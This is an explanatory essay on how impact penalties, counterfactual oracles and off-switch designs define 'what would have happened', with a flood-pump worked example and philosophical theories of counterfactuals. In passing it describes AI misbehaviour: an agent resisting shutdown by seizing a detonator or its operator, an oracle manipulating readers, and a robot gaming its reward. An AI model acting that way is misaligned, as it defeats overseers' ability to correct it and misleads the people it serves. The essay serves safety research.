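# What impact penalties, counterfactual oracles and off-switch designs mean by "what would have happened"

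## Three safety proposals and three meanings of "what would have happened"

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have been the case if something, called the antecedent, had been different. An example is that a patient would have lived if the night nurse had checked the chart. Lawyers use counterfactuals to argue that a loss would not have occurred but for the defendant's act, and engineers use them after an accident. Since about 2010, AI safety researchers have also written them into the goals they propose for AI systems. The designer scores the system by comparing what it brings about with a baseline, which is a hypothetical state or outcome, such as the world without the system or the world in which nobody read its answer. Nobody can observe a baseline, so someone has to compute it, and the score is only as definite as the rule for computing it.

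Three proposals of this type have drawn most of the attention. An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when the agent makes the world differ from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with goals such as filtering spam, which are harmless in a weak system but alarming in a very strong one, since shutting down the internet also stops spam. Their agent maximises U = u − μR, where u is its score on the task, R is the penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. The baseline is "the world in which the AI is never successfully turned on". To give that world some probability, they send the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. R then measures how much the probabilities of a great many facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange,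 depend on whether the signal arrives. Later designs changed the baseline. One option in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) is the state that would have resulted "if the agent had done nothing for the duration of the episode".

A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI rewarded for predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. Announcing an ordinary forecast can make it come true, as when a predicted rise in a share price attracts buyers. A very capable forecaster could also choose its answers for their effect on its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) therefore proposes rewarding the oracle only after an erasure event, a rare random event in which the system hides the answer from people and an automatic process later scores it against the outcome. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward.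 If F is the quantity in question and o the answer, a suitable score is −(F − o)², and the oracle does best by stating the expected value of F given erasure. The paper describes this as the value of F in "a counterfactual world where nobody ever saw" the prediction.

Off-switch designs start from the fact that an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying on. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictured a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, and an AI for which taking control of the detonator, or of the person, is only a slight extra difficulty. The remedy is to design the agent's goal so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the press. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked this out for a small model in which the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Without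 a press the agent receives its normal utility, U_N. After a press it receives a utility for shutting down, U_S, plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first term compensates the agent for what it would have achieved "if the shutdown button were not pressed". The second subtracts what the agent expects to get from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed.

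The proposals describe each of these baselines as a counterfactual, but their formulas use a conditional probability or conditional expectation, which is not the same thing. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that some form of counterfactual supposition may be preferable for anyone who cares about what turning the AI on causes, rather than what it is evidence for, but they use conditional probability for simplicity. This choice is one reason why *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this line of work, finds serious difficulties in even defining low impact, let alone building a low-impact AI.

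### Why the everyday phrase is vague

In conversation, people rarely need a rule for computing a counterfactual, because the context supplies one. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this with two sentences about Julius Caesar, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets in the Korean War. According to one, if Caesar had been in charge, he would have used the atom bomb. According to the other, he would have used catapults. A speaker discussing Caesar's brutality can assert the first, keeping his character the same but letting him learn about modern arms. The second suits a speaker who is discussing his choice of weapons and assumes he knows only the arms of his own time. No discovery about Caesar or Korea would settle which speaker is right.

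Quine's other pair of conditionals is harder to settle. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If the two composers had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Context seldom helps here, because changing either composer's nationality would make them compatriots, and nothing favours changing one over the other. Rieger (2017), in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, notes that the two leading theories disagree about these conditionals, which are both indeterminate on Robert Stalnaker's theory and both false on David Lewis's. This hardly matters for ordinary purposes, but a reward function that depends on such a conditional still has to return a number.

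In 1947 Nelson Goodman raised the general question of which facts we hold fixed when we say what would have happened. Suppose nobody strikes a dry match. It seems true that if someone had struck it, it would have lit, but that holds only if there is oxygen in the room, not too much wind, enough friction, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. The speaker silently holds these facts fixed but cannot hold every fact fixed, because the facts include that the match did not light and that the room stayed dark. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. Logical consistency is too weak a test for this, because "the match is struck" and "the match does not light" are consistent. The natural definition is that a fact is cotenable if it would still have been a fact had someone struck the match, but that is another counterfactual, so the definition is circular.

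A further problem is how the antecedent comes about, and so how much of the past has to change. In a variant that Rieger takes from J. L. Mackie, someone says of a wet match, "If you had struck that match, it would not have lit." This is true if we imagine the match struck while still wet, but false if the person who would have struck it is careful and always dries a match first.

The same applies to baselines. Suppose an AI runs a town's flood pump and a storm passed last night without damage. A sensible person might give any of three answers about what would have happened if the AI had been off, and each assigns a different effect to the AI. One is that the streets would have flooded. Another is that the duty engineer would have seen the AI was off and started the pump by hand. The third is that there would have been no storm, since the operators seldom leave the AI off when one is coming.

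Quine concluded that counterfactuals have no place in the finished language of science. Lewis thought their vagueness was tolerable, because many counterfactuals stay true on every reasonable way of making them precise. He made them precise with a similarity ordering, which ranks possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. Computer scientists mostly write their causal assumptions as equations instead, and use them to calculate what would have happened.

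### Structural causal models and three operations

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for every influence that the modeller has left out. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, uses a version in which the noise terms are independent of one another and the equations are deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms. Given the values of the noise terms, one can compute every variable by working through the equations in causal order.

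The equations have a direction, so Barbero and Sandu (2019), in *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams*, write them with the sign := instead of an equals sign. A storm causes flood damage, so the equation for damage has the storm on its right-hand side. We can't reverse the equation to conclude that flood damage causes storms.

Three different operations on such a model can claim to say what happens "with the AI off".

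Conditioning restricts a probability distribution to the cases where an event occurs. To find P(Y | X = x), we discard every case where X has another value, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and read off the probability of Y. Conditioning leaves the equations unchanged. The result is the probability an observer should assign to Y after learning that X = x, taking into account what the observer can infer about the causes of X.

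An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. It replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves every other equation unchanged. One then recomputes the model. Because X no longer depends on its usual causes, its value gives no information about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of counterfactuals based on interventions, in which a conditional is true if its "then" part holds after an intervention that makes its "if" part true.

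The single-case counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this very case, given what was in fact observed in it. It takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise. Use the evidence about the case to work out which values of the noise terms could have produced it, and with what probabilities.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for the antecedent variable with the hypothetical value.
3. Recompute. Run the altered equations with the noise from step 1.

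Barbero and Sandu illustrate the order of the steps with a question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who asks how probable it is that a patient who died under treatment would have recovered without it. One first uses the evidence to select the patients who were treated and died, then sets the treatment to zero for those patients. Intervening first would leave no treated patients to select. Barbero and Sandu's logic has separate symbols for conditioning and intervening, so that a formula can apply one inside the other.

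People appear to do something similar without equations. Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, describe an account of how viewers judge collisions between balls. Ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To judge whether A made the difference, the viewer keeps the rest of the scene as it was, removes A, and imagines whether B would have missed the gate.

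### A flood pump run by an AI

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the three operations can lie. On any day a storm comes with probability 0.2. The operators have the AI on with probability 0.9 on stormy days and 0.5 on other days. Damage occurs only in storms. If the AI is off during a storm, damage is certain. If the AI is on, damage occurs only when the pump fails, which has probability 0.25. As a structural causal model:

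- Storm := N, where N is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.
- AI := 1 (on) if M is below 0.5 + 0.4 × Storm, and otherwise 0 (off), where M is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Damage := Storm × (1 − AI + AI × Fault), where Fault is 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0.

N, M and Fault are the noise terms. The equation for damage assumes that nobody, including the duty engineer, starts the pump by hand when the AI is off. This is an assumption about the town and can't be derived by calculation.

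The table lists every type of day. Its last two columns give the result of setting the AI on or off while keeping the storm and the pump's state as they are in that row.

| Storm | AI | Pump, if run | Probability | Damage | Damage with AI set on | Damage with AI set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | works | 0.135 | no | no | yes |
| yes | on | fails | 0.045 | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | off | works | 0.015 | yes | no | yes |
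| yes | off | fails | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| no | on | either | 0.400 | no | no | no |
| no | off | either | 0.400 | no | no | no |

Conditioning compares how often damage occurs on days when the AI is on and on days when it is off. The three rows with the AI on have a total probability of 0.58, and the one with damage has 0.045, so P(damage | on) = 0.045 / 0.58, or about 0.078. The rows with the AI off total 0.42, of which 0.02 is damage, so P(damage | off) = 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.048. Damage is over 60 per cent more common on days when the AI is on, so by this measure the AI looks harmful.

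In a storm the AI cuts the probability of damage from 1 to 0.25, and on dry days it makes no difference. Damage is still more likely given that the AI is on, because the operators turn it on more often in bad weather. Storms occur on 31 per cent of the days with the AI on and on fewer than 5 per cent of the days with it off. Learning that the AI was off is therefore evidence of good weather, which entirely explains the low figure of 0.048. As in Mackie's example of the careful striker, we assume that the antecedent came about in its normal way, from its normal causes.

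Intervening removes the link, because the operators' habits no longer determine whether the AI is on. Under do(AI = on), storms keep their probability of 0.2, so the probability of damage is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Under do(AI = off), every storm does damage, so the probability is 0.20. The AI now appears to reduce the probability of damage by 0.15. The last two columns of the table give the same totals.

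Damage currently occurs on 6.5 per cent of days. If a town council picked the wrong operation, read the conditional figures as the effect of the AI, and ordered it off for good, damage would rise to 20 per cent of days. Leaving the AI on every day would instead lower it to 5 per cent.

Suppose that on one particular day the AI was on and damage occurred. Only the second row fits this evidence, so the noise must have been a storm and a pump fault. If we set the AI to off and recompute, the storm still does its damage, so the AI neither caused nor prevented any damage that day. Richens and colleagues would say that the probability of necessity is zero. The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the supposed cause, given that both were in fact present.

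On other days the answer is different and may not be definite. If the AI was on and there was no damage, the day was either dry or stormy with a working pump. The AI averted damage only in the stormy case, which has probability 0.135 / 0.535, or about 0.25. If the AI was off and a storm did damage, nobody ran the pump, so the evidence doesn't show whether it would have worked. If the AI had been on, damage would still have occurred with probability 0.25. This second figure assumes that something about the idle pump, such as a blocked intake, already determined whether it would work. If pumps fail because of something that arises only while they run, the row "off, fails" is harder to interpret, and structural models have limits of this sort.

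Averaging the single-case answers over days does not give the interventional answer. Across all the days when the AI was on, the probability that damage would have occurred with it off is 0.18 / 0.58, or 0.31. The interventional figure is lower, at 0.20, because it covers all days, and the days when the AI was on are stormier than most. The answers so far to "how much damage would there have been without the AI?" are 0.048, 0.20, 0.31 and, for the one bad day, certain damage, and each is correct under a different reading of the question.

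### What random switching repairs

Suppose the operators stop watching the sky and toss a weighted coin that turns the AI on with probability 0.58, as often as before, whatever the weather. Storms now occur on a fifth of the days with the AI on and a fifth of the days with it off. The probability that the AI is on, a storm comes and the pump fails is 0.58 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.029, so the probability of damage given that the AI is on is 0.029 / 0.58 = 0.05. The probability that the AI is off and a storm comes is 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084, so the probability of damage given that the AI is off is 0.084 / 0.42 = 0.20. Conditioning now gives exactly the figures that intervening gave. This holds for any weighting that leaves both outcomes possible, because the coin shares no causes with the damage.

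This explains the unusual hardware in two of the proposals. The wire through the unstable gas and the oracle's erasure event both serve as coin flips. If nothing that affects the gas also affects the Shanghai stock exchange by some other route, then conditioning on a blocked signal is equivalent to blocking it by hand, and Armstrong and Levinstein's formula matches their verbal description. The same holds for erasure if the device that triggers it is really random. The off-switch design has no such device. People press a button because of what they have seen, much as the pump's operators act on the forecast, and nothing in the model of Soares and colleagues makes the press random. An expectation conditional on "no press" can therefore reflect whatever kept people from pressing.

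Assigning treatment by coin toss does not show what would have happened in a single case, though. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive, so a randomised trial of any size would find them equal. Yet in their model, half of the patients killed by Treatment 2, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it, whereas Treatment 1 kills no one. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so the model's equations have to assume how the two outcomes are related.

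Some safety proposals do use baselines of this single-case type. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) redraws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram that puts the actual world and the hypothetical one side by side, and rewards the oracle in the hypothetical one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) comes close to the three steps with the example of a robot at a concert venue. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, but it later earns reward by serving drinks to guests with wristbands, so it gives everybody one. In the repaired version, the reward for a drink depends on whether "the customer would have a wristband if we always checked for ID". To compute this, one infers from the record how likely it is that the guest is an adult, then reruns the evening from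 that starting point with an ID check in place of whatever the robot did. The robot no longer gains by giving wristbands to minors. This differs from the full three steps because only the starting point is inferred from the evidence. Later chance events happen afresh in the rerun, whereas the full three steps would keep them as they were.

### Four things a baseline clause must settle

Anyone who writes "what would have happened" into a reward, or judges a clause containing the phrase, can check whether the clause specifies four decisions. If it leaves one open, whoever implements it will make that decision, perhaps without noticing.

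1. The antecedent. Which event differs, when, and how does it come about? "The AI is off" may mean that a signal failed, that nobody ever built the machine, or that the agent did nothing for one time step. These can lead to quite different worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people who find the start signal blocked will probably just try again, so their world without the AI may soon have the AI in it.

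2. What stays fixed. This is Goodman's question. A clause about the flood pump has to say whether the storm carries over to the hypothetical day, and whether the duty engineer may step in. Conditioning lets the weather shift with the antecedent. Intervention keeps the mechanisms and the overall odds of a storm. The single-case counterfactual also keeps the particular storm that came.

3. How chance enters. On the day when the AI was on and damage occurred, keeping the actual weather gives a baseline of certain damage and an effect of zero. Drawing the weather afresh gives a baseline of 0.20, and charges the AI with 0.80 of a flood that it did nothing to cause.

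4. What the score compares. It may set one outcome against another, one probability against another, or, as in the off-switch design, one expected utility against another. It must also say whether improvements count. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's candidates for R is the largest gap between two probabilities, in either direction. Applied to damage alone, it gives the pump's AI a penalty of 0.03 with conditional probabilities and 0.15 with interventional ones, so the operation that correctly shows the AI to be protective also yields the heavier penalty. The measure of harm that Richens and colleagues propose counts only the cases in which things would have gone better under the default action. With "off" as the default, the table has no such row, and the AI's harm is zero.

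## Choosing the nearest possible world

A sensible person could give several answers about what would have happened last night without the flood pump's AI. Philosophers who work with possible worlds choose the answer that changes the actual world least. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. To evaluate a counterfactual, they take the worlds where the antecedent, the "if" part, is true, find the one or ones nearest to ours, and check whether the consequent, the "then" part, is true there. Stalnaker and Lewis worked out the two standard versions of this method. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which worlds count as nearest.

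### One nearest world or several

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how people decide whether to believe a conditional. His example was an item on a true-or-false opinion survey: if the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons. Building on a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey, he had the respondent add the antecedent to her beliefs, adjust the others just enough to stay consistent, and check whether she then believes the consequent. To define when a conditional is true, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world. A selection function f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns one world, f(A, w). "If A, then C" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w).

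The function has to meet four conditions:

1. A is true in the selected world.
2. The function returns the "absurd world", where even contradictions are true, only if A is impossible.
3. If A is already true at w, the function returns w itself.
4. If B is true in the world selected for A, and A is true in the world selected for B, then the two selections are the same world.

Conditions 3 and 4 put the selected worlds in a single order, with w first. Many selection functions satisfy all four conditions, and Stalnaker expected context rather than logic to determine which one applies, much as listeners use context to work out which people a speaker means by "everyone". A reward function has no conversational context, so its designer has to specify the selection function explicitly.

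This structure alone makes some plausible inferences invalid. "If this match were struck, it would light" can be true while "if this match had been soaked overnight and were struck, it would light" is false, because in the nearest world where the match is struck, it hasn't been soaked. Similarly, an auditor who has established what would have happened with the AI off can't assume the same result for the AI being off during a power cut. Chains of conditionals can fail too. In Stalnaker's example, if J. Edgar Hoover had been born a Russian he would have been a communist, and if he were a communist he would be a traitor, but it does not follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor.

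*Counterfactuals* (Lewis, 1973) drops the assumption that exactly one world is nearest. On its theory, "if A, then C" is true if some world with both A and C is nearer than any world with A and without C, or if A is impossible. When there is a set of nearest worlds with A, the conditional is true exactly when C is true in all of them.

Lewis chose the more complicated wording because he thought there might be no nearest worlds. If someone were over seven feet tall, a height of seven feet and half an inch would be nearer the truth than seven feet and one inch, seven feet and a third of an inch would be nearer still, and so on without end. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) that this example is a problem for Lewis's own account. The account implies, for every number n, that the person would be less than 1/n of an inch over seven feet, and no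 height over seven feet satisfies all of these claims. Changing the antecedent to "at least seven feet" gives a height of exactly seven feet, to infinitely many decimal places. A designer could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a clause compares a data centre's controller with what would have happened "if it had used less power than it did", and closeness in power use counts towards nearness. Worlds with smaller savings are then always nearer, so the saving becomes too small to measure and the controller's effect is as close to zero as one likes.

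Ties cause more trouble in practice. As *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* notes, a world where both composers are French and a world where both are Italian seem equally close to ours. Lewis counts "if they had been compatriots, they would both have been French" and its Italian counterpart as false, because neither outcome holds in both worlds. Stalnaker's 1968 theory selects a single nearest world, so it makes one of these claims true. In 1981 he kept the single nearest world but allowed that nothing may settle which world it is. A claim is then true if it is true under every admissible selection function, false if it is false under every one, and indeterminate if they disagree, as they do about the composers.

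The difference between "false" and "indeterminate" matters once someone writes code. Suppose there was a storm, and two worlds without the AI are equally near. In one, the duty engineer starts the pump and prevents damage. In the other, nobody starts it and there is damage. On Lewis's theory, "there would have been damage" is false, so a programmer who records damage in the baseline only if that sentence is true will record none. But "there would have been no damage" is also false, so a programmer who records damage unless that sentence is true will record damage. The two programmers get opposite baselines from the same theory and the same facts. Stalnaker's third value, "indeterminate", at least shows that something is missing, though it does not supply a number.

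### Nixon's button and the AI's twin

Lewis's 1973 book used "similarity" in roughly its everyday sense. Kit Fine gave the best-known counterexample in his 1975 review of the book. Suppose President Nixon had a working button that launched nuclear missiles. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses the button, a wire fails and no missiles launch is more like ours overall than a world devastated by nuclear war. Lewis's theory therefore implies that if Nixon had pressed the button, the signal would have failed.

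Whenever an event makes a large difference, judging nearness by overall resemblance makes worlds in which something cancels that difference count as nearer. Baselines are usually meant to detect large differences, so this is a serious defect.

Suppose a company trained two models on the same data, with different random starting values, and deployed one of them. Of all the worlds that fit the clause "if this AI had never been deployed", the one most like ours is probably the one where the company deployed the other model instead. That model would answer the same users in nearly the same words, and the following years would look nearly the same.

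The flood pump example shows the size of the error. Suppose the twin is slightly worse than the AI, so that its pump fails in 26 per cent of storms instead of 25. The probability of damage on a given day is then 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 with the twin, against 0.05 with the AI. By this comparison, the AI lowers the probability of damage by 0.002, whereas the comparison with an idle pump gave a reduction of 0.15.

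Harm drops out of the penalty in the same way. If the AI keeps the town dry by sending the water into the next village, its twin probably does the same, so the baseline also contains a flooded village and the penalty is close to zero. Raising the penalty's weight μ won't help much, since μ only multiplies that small number.

Sometimes the twin is the right comparison. If the company had a contract to supply a controller and had the twin ready, the town would have got the twin, and choosing this AI over its twin made little difference. But overall resemblance selects the twin whether or not anyone would have deployed it, just as it selects the failed wire no matter how sound Nixon's wiring was.

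### Lewis's ranked criteria

Lewis replied in 1979, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, that the relevant kind of similarity is not the kind people judge at a glance. He proposed to work backwards from the counterfactuals we accept to the ordering that would make them true. His ordering uses four criteria, from most to least important:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
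2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, even facts that matter greatly to us.

Suppose the laws are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. If Nixon presses the button and no law is broken, that world must differ from ours at all times, so it has no region of perfect match. Now suppose a miracle occurs, which for Lewis means an event that breaks our world's laws. A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain shortly before the press, and from then on everything obeys the laws. This world matches ours perfectly until the miracle and contains only one small violation. Since perfect match outranks the avoidance of small violations, the world with the miracle is nearer,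 and in that world the signal travels down the wire and the missiles launch.

Fine's world needs a second small miracle to stop the signal, but that miracle does not restore a perfect match with our world. Nixon remembers pressing the button, his fingerprint is on it, and light reflected from his finger is travelling into space. Later history therefore resembles ours only approximately, and approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. Removing every trace would restore the perfect match but would take a large and varied miracle, which the first criterion forbids. So the holocaust world is nearest, which is the correct result.

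The criteria help less with the undeployed AI. They remove most of the twin's advantage, because the twin's world resembles ours only approximately after the launch, but they do not exclude the twin. The miracle might make the engineer on duty decide against the launch, or it might make her type the name of the twin's file. Either way, the world has one small miracle and matches ours perfectly up to the same moment. Lewis gave approximate similarity "little or no" weight and did not settle which. If it has a little, the twin's world is nearer. If it has none, the two worlds tie, and on Stalnaker's 1981 treatment it is indeterminate whether the AI lowered the probability of damage by 0.002 or by 0.15.

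The second criterion has another odd result. Suppose the operators could have switched the AI off on any day last year, and a clause refers to what would have happened "if they had switched it off at some point during the year". A later miracle leaves more of history matching ours, so the nearest world is one where they switch it off in the last moments of 31 December. The AI's measured effect on the year is then almost nothing, so the clause has to specify a date.

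### Gretta's egg

Lewis's criteria don't refer to the order of events in time. He did not want to rule out backward causation by definition, so he hoped to derive the fixity of the past from a fact about our world. He thought that a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but that only a huge one could make a different world converge with ours, because it would have to change the many traces left by that world's different past.

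Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, shows that a small miracle can do this too. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and at 8:05 it is cooked. To find the nearest world where she does not crack it, Lewis would put a small miracle just before 8:00, so that she returns the egg to the fridge. Elga instead takes the exact state of the world at 8:05, shifts a few molecules in the pan, and runs the laws backwards.

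If we run the laws backwards from the unaltered state, the cooked egg becomes raw. It uncooks, while vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell. This takes extraordinarily precise coordination among the molecules. Of all the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan, those that behave this way occupy a tiny volume of the space of possibilities, scattered so thinly that almost every neighbouring arrangement behaves differently. In the altered state, the shifted molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form, so the egg stays in the pan.

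In the ordinary direction of time, the egg in the altered world formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime and has been growing fresher ever since. Nobody cracked it, yet at 8:05 Gretta remembers cracking it and a neighbour's videotape seems to show her doing so. This world contains one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards, so Lewis's criteria give no reason to rank it below the world where the egg goes back in the fridge. If it is at least as near to ours, then it is not true that there would have been no cooked egg if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg.

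An impact penalty built on these criteria would have the same problem. Suppose an AI opens a floodgate at noon, and the penalty compares the result with what would have happened if it had not. By Elga's method, there is a world where the AI does nothing at noon but everything from 12:05 onwards is exactly as it actually was, including the open gate and the water in the meadow. Opening the gate has zero impact when measured against that world at any time after 12:05.

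A designer can avoid this by stipulating that everything before a given time stays as it was and only later events may differ. Elga's objection is a bigger problem for Lewis's explanation of why the past is fixed than for a rule that fixes it. Another repair counts a match only when the matching fact does not causally depend on the antecedent. Applying this test requires a list of what causes what, which is also the starting point for causal models.

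Saying exactly where the change goes is harder. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that if determinism is true, we must either break a law of nature, as Lewis does, or keep the laws and change the whole past back to the Big Bang, as the philosopher Cian Dorr prefers. Hájek finds Dorr's option more plausible, but thinks both options leave many ways to make the change, with different later results. Breaking a law is not a problem in a computer simulation, where a programmer can overwrite a variable, but the programmer still has to choose which variable to overwrite and when.

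### Hájek's argument from chance and vague antecedents

Hájek argues that even with an acceptable ranking of worlds, most precise counterfactuals would not be true. His target is objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Only the act a person actually performs has consequences, so someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub can compare the two acts only by asking what would have happened if they had gone to the pub.

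If the world is chancy, that question often has no precise true answer. If someone in the pub would have tossed a coin, it might have landed heads or it might have landed tails, so it is not true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Hájek describes a psychopath who could set a doomsday device to go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is not true that billions of people would die if he did this, because the coin might land tails. A theory based only on what would happen therefore misses what is wrong with the act.

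Even if the world is deterministic, the comparison fails because the antecedent is too vague. "If you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second. A difference that small can change which sperm reaches which egg, and so who is born, and the effects spread through the rest of history. Some of the resulting futures are wonderful and others dreadful, so the antecedent doesn't determine how good the future would have been, even within moderate bounds.

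One could make the antecedent more precise, but nobody can decide to arrive at 17 milliseconds past the second instead of 18, a problem Hájek calls clumsiness. People can choose an act more easily when it is loosely specified, but the looser it is, the less there is a fact about what would follow. Even an exact act would not settle what follows, because deterministic laws require the state of the whole world as input, and one person's arrival at a pub is a tiny part of that.

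Hájek counts these precise counterfactuals as false, while on Stalnaker's later view they are indeterminate. Hájek's argument requires only that they are not true, which holds on both views. He thinks the problem spreads quickly to other moral theories. It applies equally to a reward function that ranks an AI's acts by what would have followed from each, since that ranking uses the same kind of counterfactual.

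How much this matters depends on which outcome the clause refers to. A penalty might use the closing numbers that the Shanghai stock exchange would have had without the AI, but those figures do not exist. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of such facts. If a storm has already broken, it is much safer to claim that leaving a pump idle would have led to some flooding by morning. That outcome is broadly described and close in time, and Hájek considers restricting consequentialism to consequences of roughly this kind.

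He also objects to any nearest-world theory, however it ranks worlds. Most people he asked rejected the sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy." But if worlds where we are in Rome are nearer than worlds where we are in Baghdad, the theory ignores Baghdad and makes the sentence true. A baseline defined as what would have happened "if the AI had been off or in manual mode" can fail in the same way. If manual mode is nearer to what actually happened, the baseline leaves out the case where the AI is off.

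### Replies to Hájek

Many philosophers reply that the standards for "would" depend on context. On this view, someone who says that a dropped plate would have fallen to the floor is right to ignore the tiny chance that it would have flown off sideways. This is plausible for plates but doesn't help with coin tosses, because no reasonable standard lets us ignore a chance of one half.

Ignoring small chances is also risky when there are many of them. On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories, if each of several things would have happened, then all of them would have happened together. Suppose that a clause ignores any chance of 0.001 or less, and that without the AI a region would have relied on 1,000 independent pumps, each with a 0.001 chance of failing. Under the clause, each pump would have worked. It follows that all of them would have worked, although the chance of that is 0.999 to the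 power of 1,000, or about 0.37. With 5,000 pumps the chance is below 0.01, and the AI would be compared with a faultless record that the region would almost certainly not have had.

A better reply moves the uncertainty into the consequent. Even if it is not true that the coin would have landed heads, it can be true that heads would have had a chance of one half. If heads would kill six billion people, the expected number of deaths from wiring up the device is three billion, which is reason enough to condemn doing so. Hájek wants to replace nearest worlds with conditional chances (the chance of the consequent given the antecedent). The formulas for the counterfactual oracle and the off-switch already use expected values, so they do not depend on how each coin would have landed.

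But conditional chances change over time, so the clause has to specify when to take them. In the flood-pump model, the chance of damage given that the AI is off is about 0.048 before the weather is settled and 1 once a storm has broken. Hájek describes a typical counterfactual as a prediction made from a hypothetical change at some moment in history. In this model, moving that moment a few hours later raises the baseline about twentyfold. This still leaves open how a penalty should compare two chancy histories.

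Other philosophers hold that for every antecedent there is a fact about which complete world would have come about, even if nobody could find it out. People's judgements of probability give this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people put the chance that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads, if someone had tossed it, at 50 per cent. If the claim were certainly false, they should put it at zero. In *Talking about worlds*, Mandelkern uses such judgements to argue that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" must be true. He also uses them to reject the principle that "it might not have landed heads" rules out "it would have landed heads". Hájek uses that principle to make his case quickly, though he says he does not need it.

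He mainly objects that nothing in the ordinary facts about the world makes these extra truths true. There would have to be one for every possible antecedent, and then more about what those truths would have been if things had been different. The dispute matters less to someone designing a reward, because a machine can't look up how an untossed coin would have landed. Even if there is a fact, the machine must assign probabilities to the possible answers and use an expected value.

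### What a designer would have to supply

A program that computed a baseline by finding the nearest world would need a set of candidate worlds. No computer can store a complete world, so the candidates would be runs of a simulation, and the duty engineer can step in only if the simulation includes one. The designer would also have to specify the time up to which every candidate shares our history and the rules by which each one develops afterward.

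The next step is to choose a numerical measure of nearness. Counting matching facts is not neutral, because the result depends on how the designer divides the world into facts. If the list contains a thousand share prices and one entry for flooding, the nearest world will be one that preserves the share prices, whether or not the streets flood. Each item therefore needs a weight, and neither Stalnaker's four conditions nor Lewis's four criteria specify the weights.

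The program also needs a rule for ties. Suppose that three worlds without the AI are equally near, and that the duty engineer, working by hand, fails to prevent damage in half of all storms:

| Nearest world without the AI | Probability of damage | Difference from 0.05 with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The twin runs the pump | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| The duty engineer runs the pump | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Nobody runs the pump | 0.20 | 0.15 |

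The smallest difference is 0.002, the average is about 0.067, and the largest is 0.15, 75 times the smallest. Damage is more likely in all three worlds than it was with the AI, so the claim that damage would have been more likely without the AI is true on both theories. Neither theory gives a single figure for how much more likely.

Finally, the designer has to say which real action counts as the supposed change. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows why with an imagined conversation. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that A will not change if Omar intervenes to set B to 5. Omar tries something and A changes. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his next attempt only because it produces the result she predicted, so no experiment could show that she was wrong.

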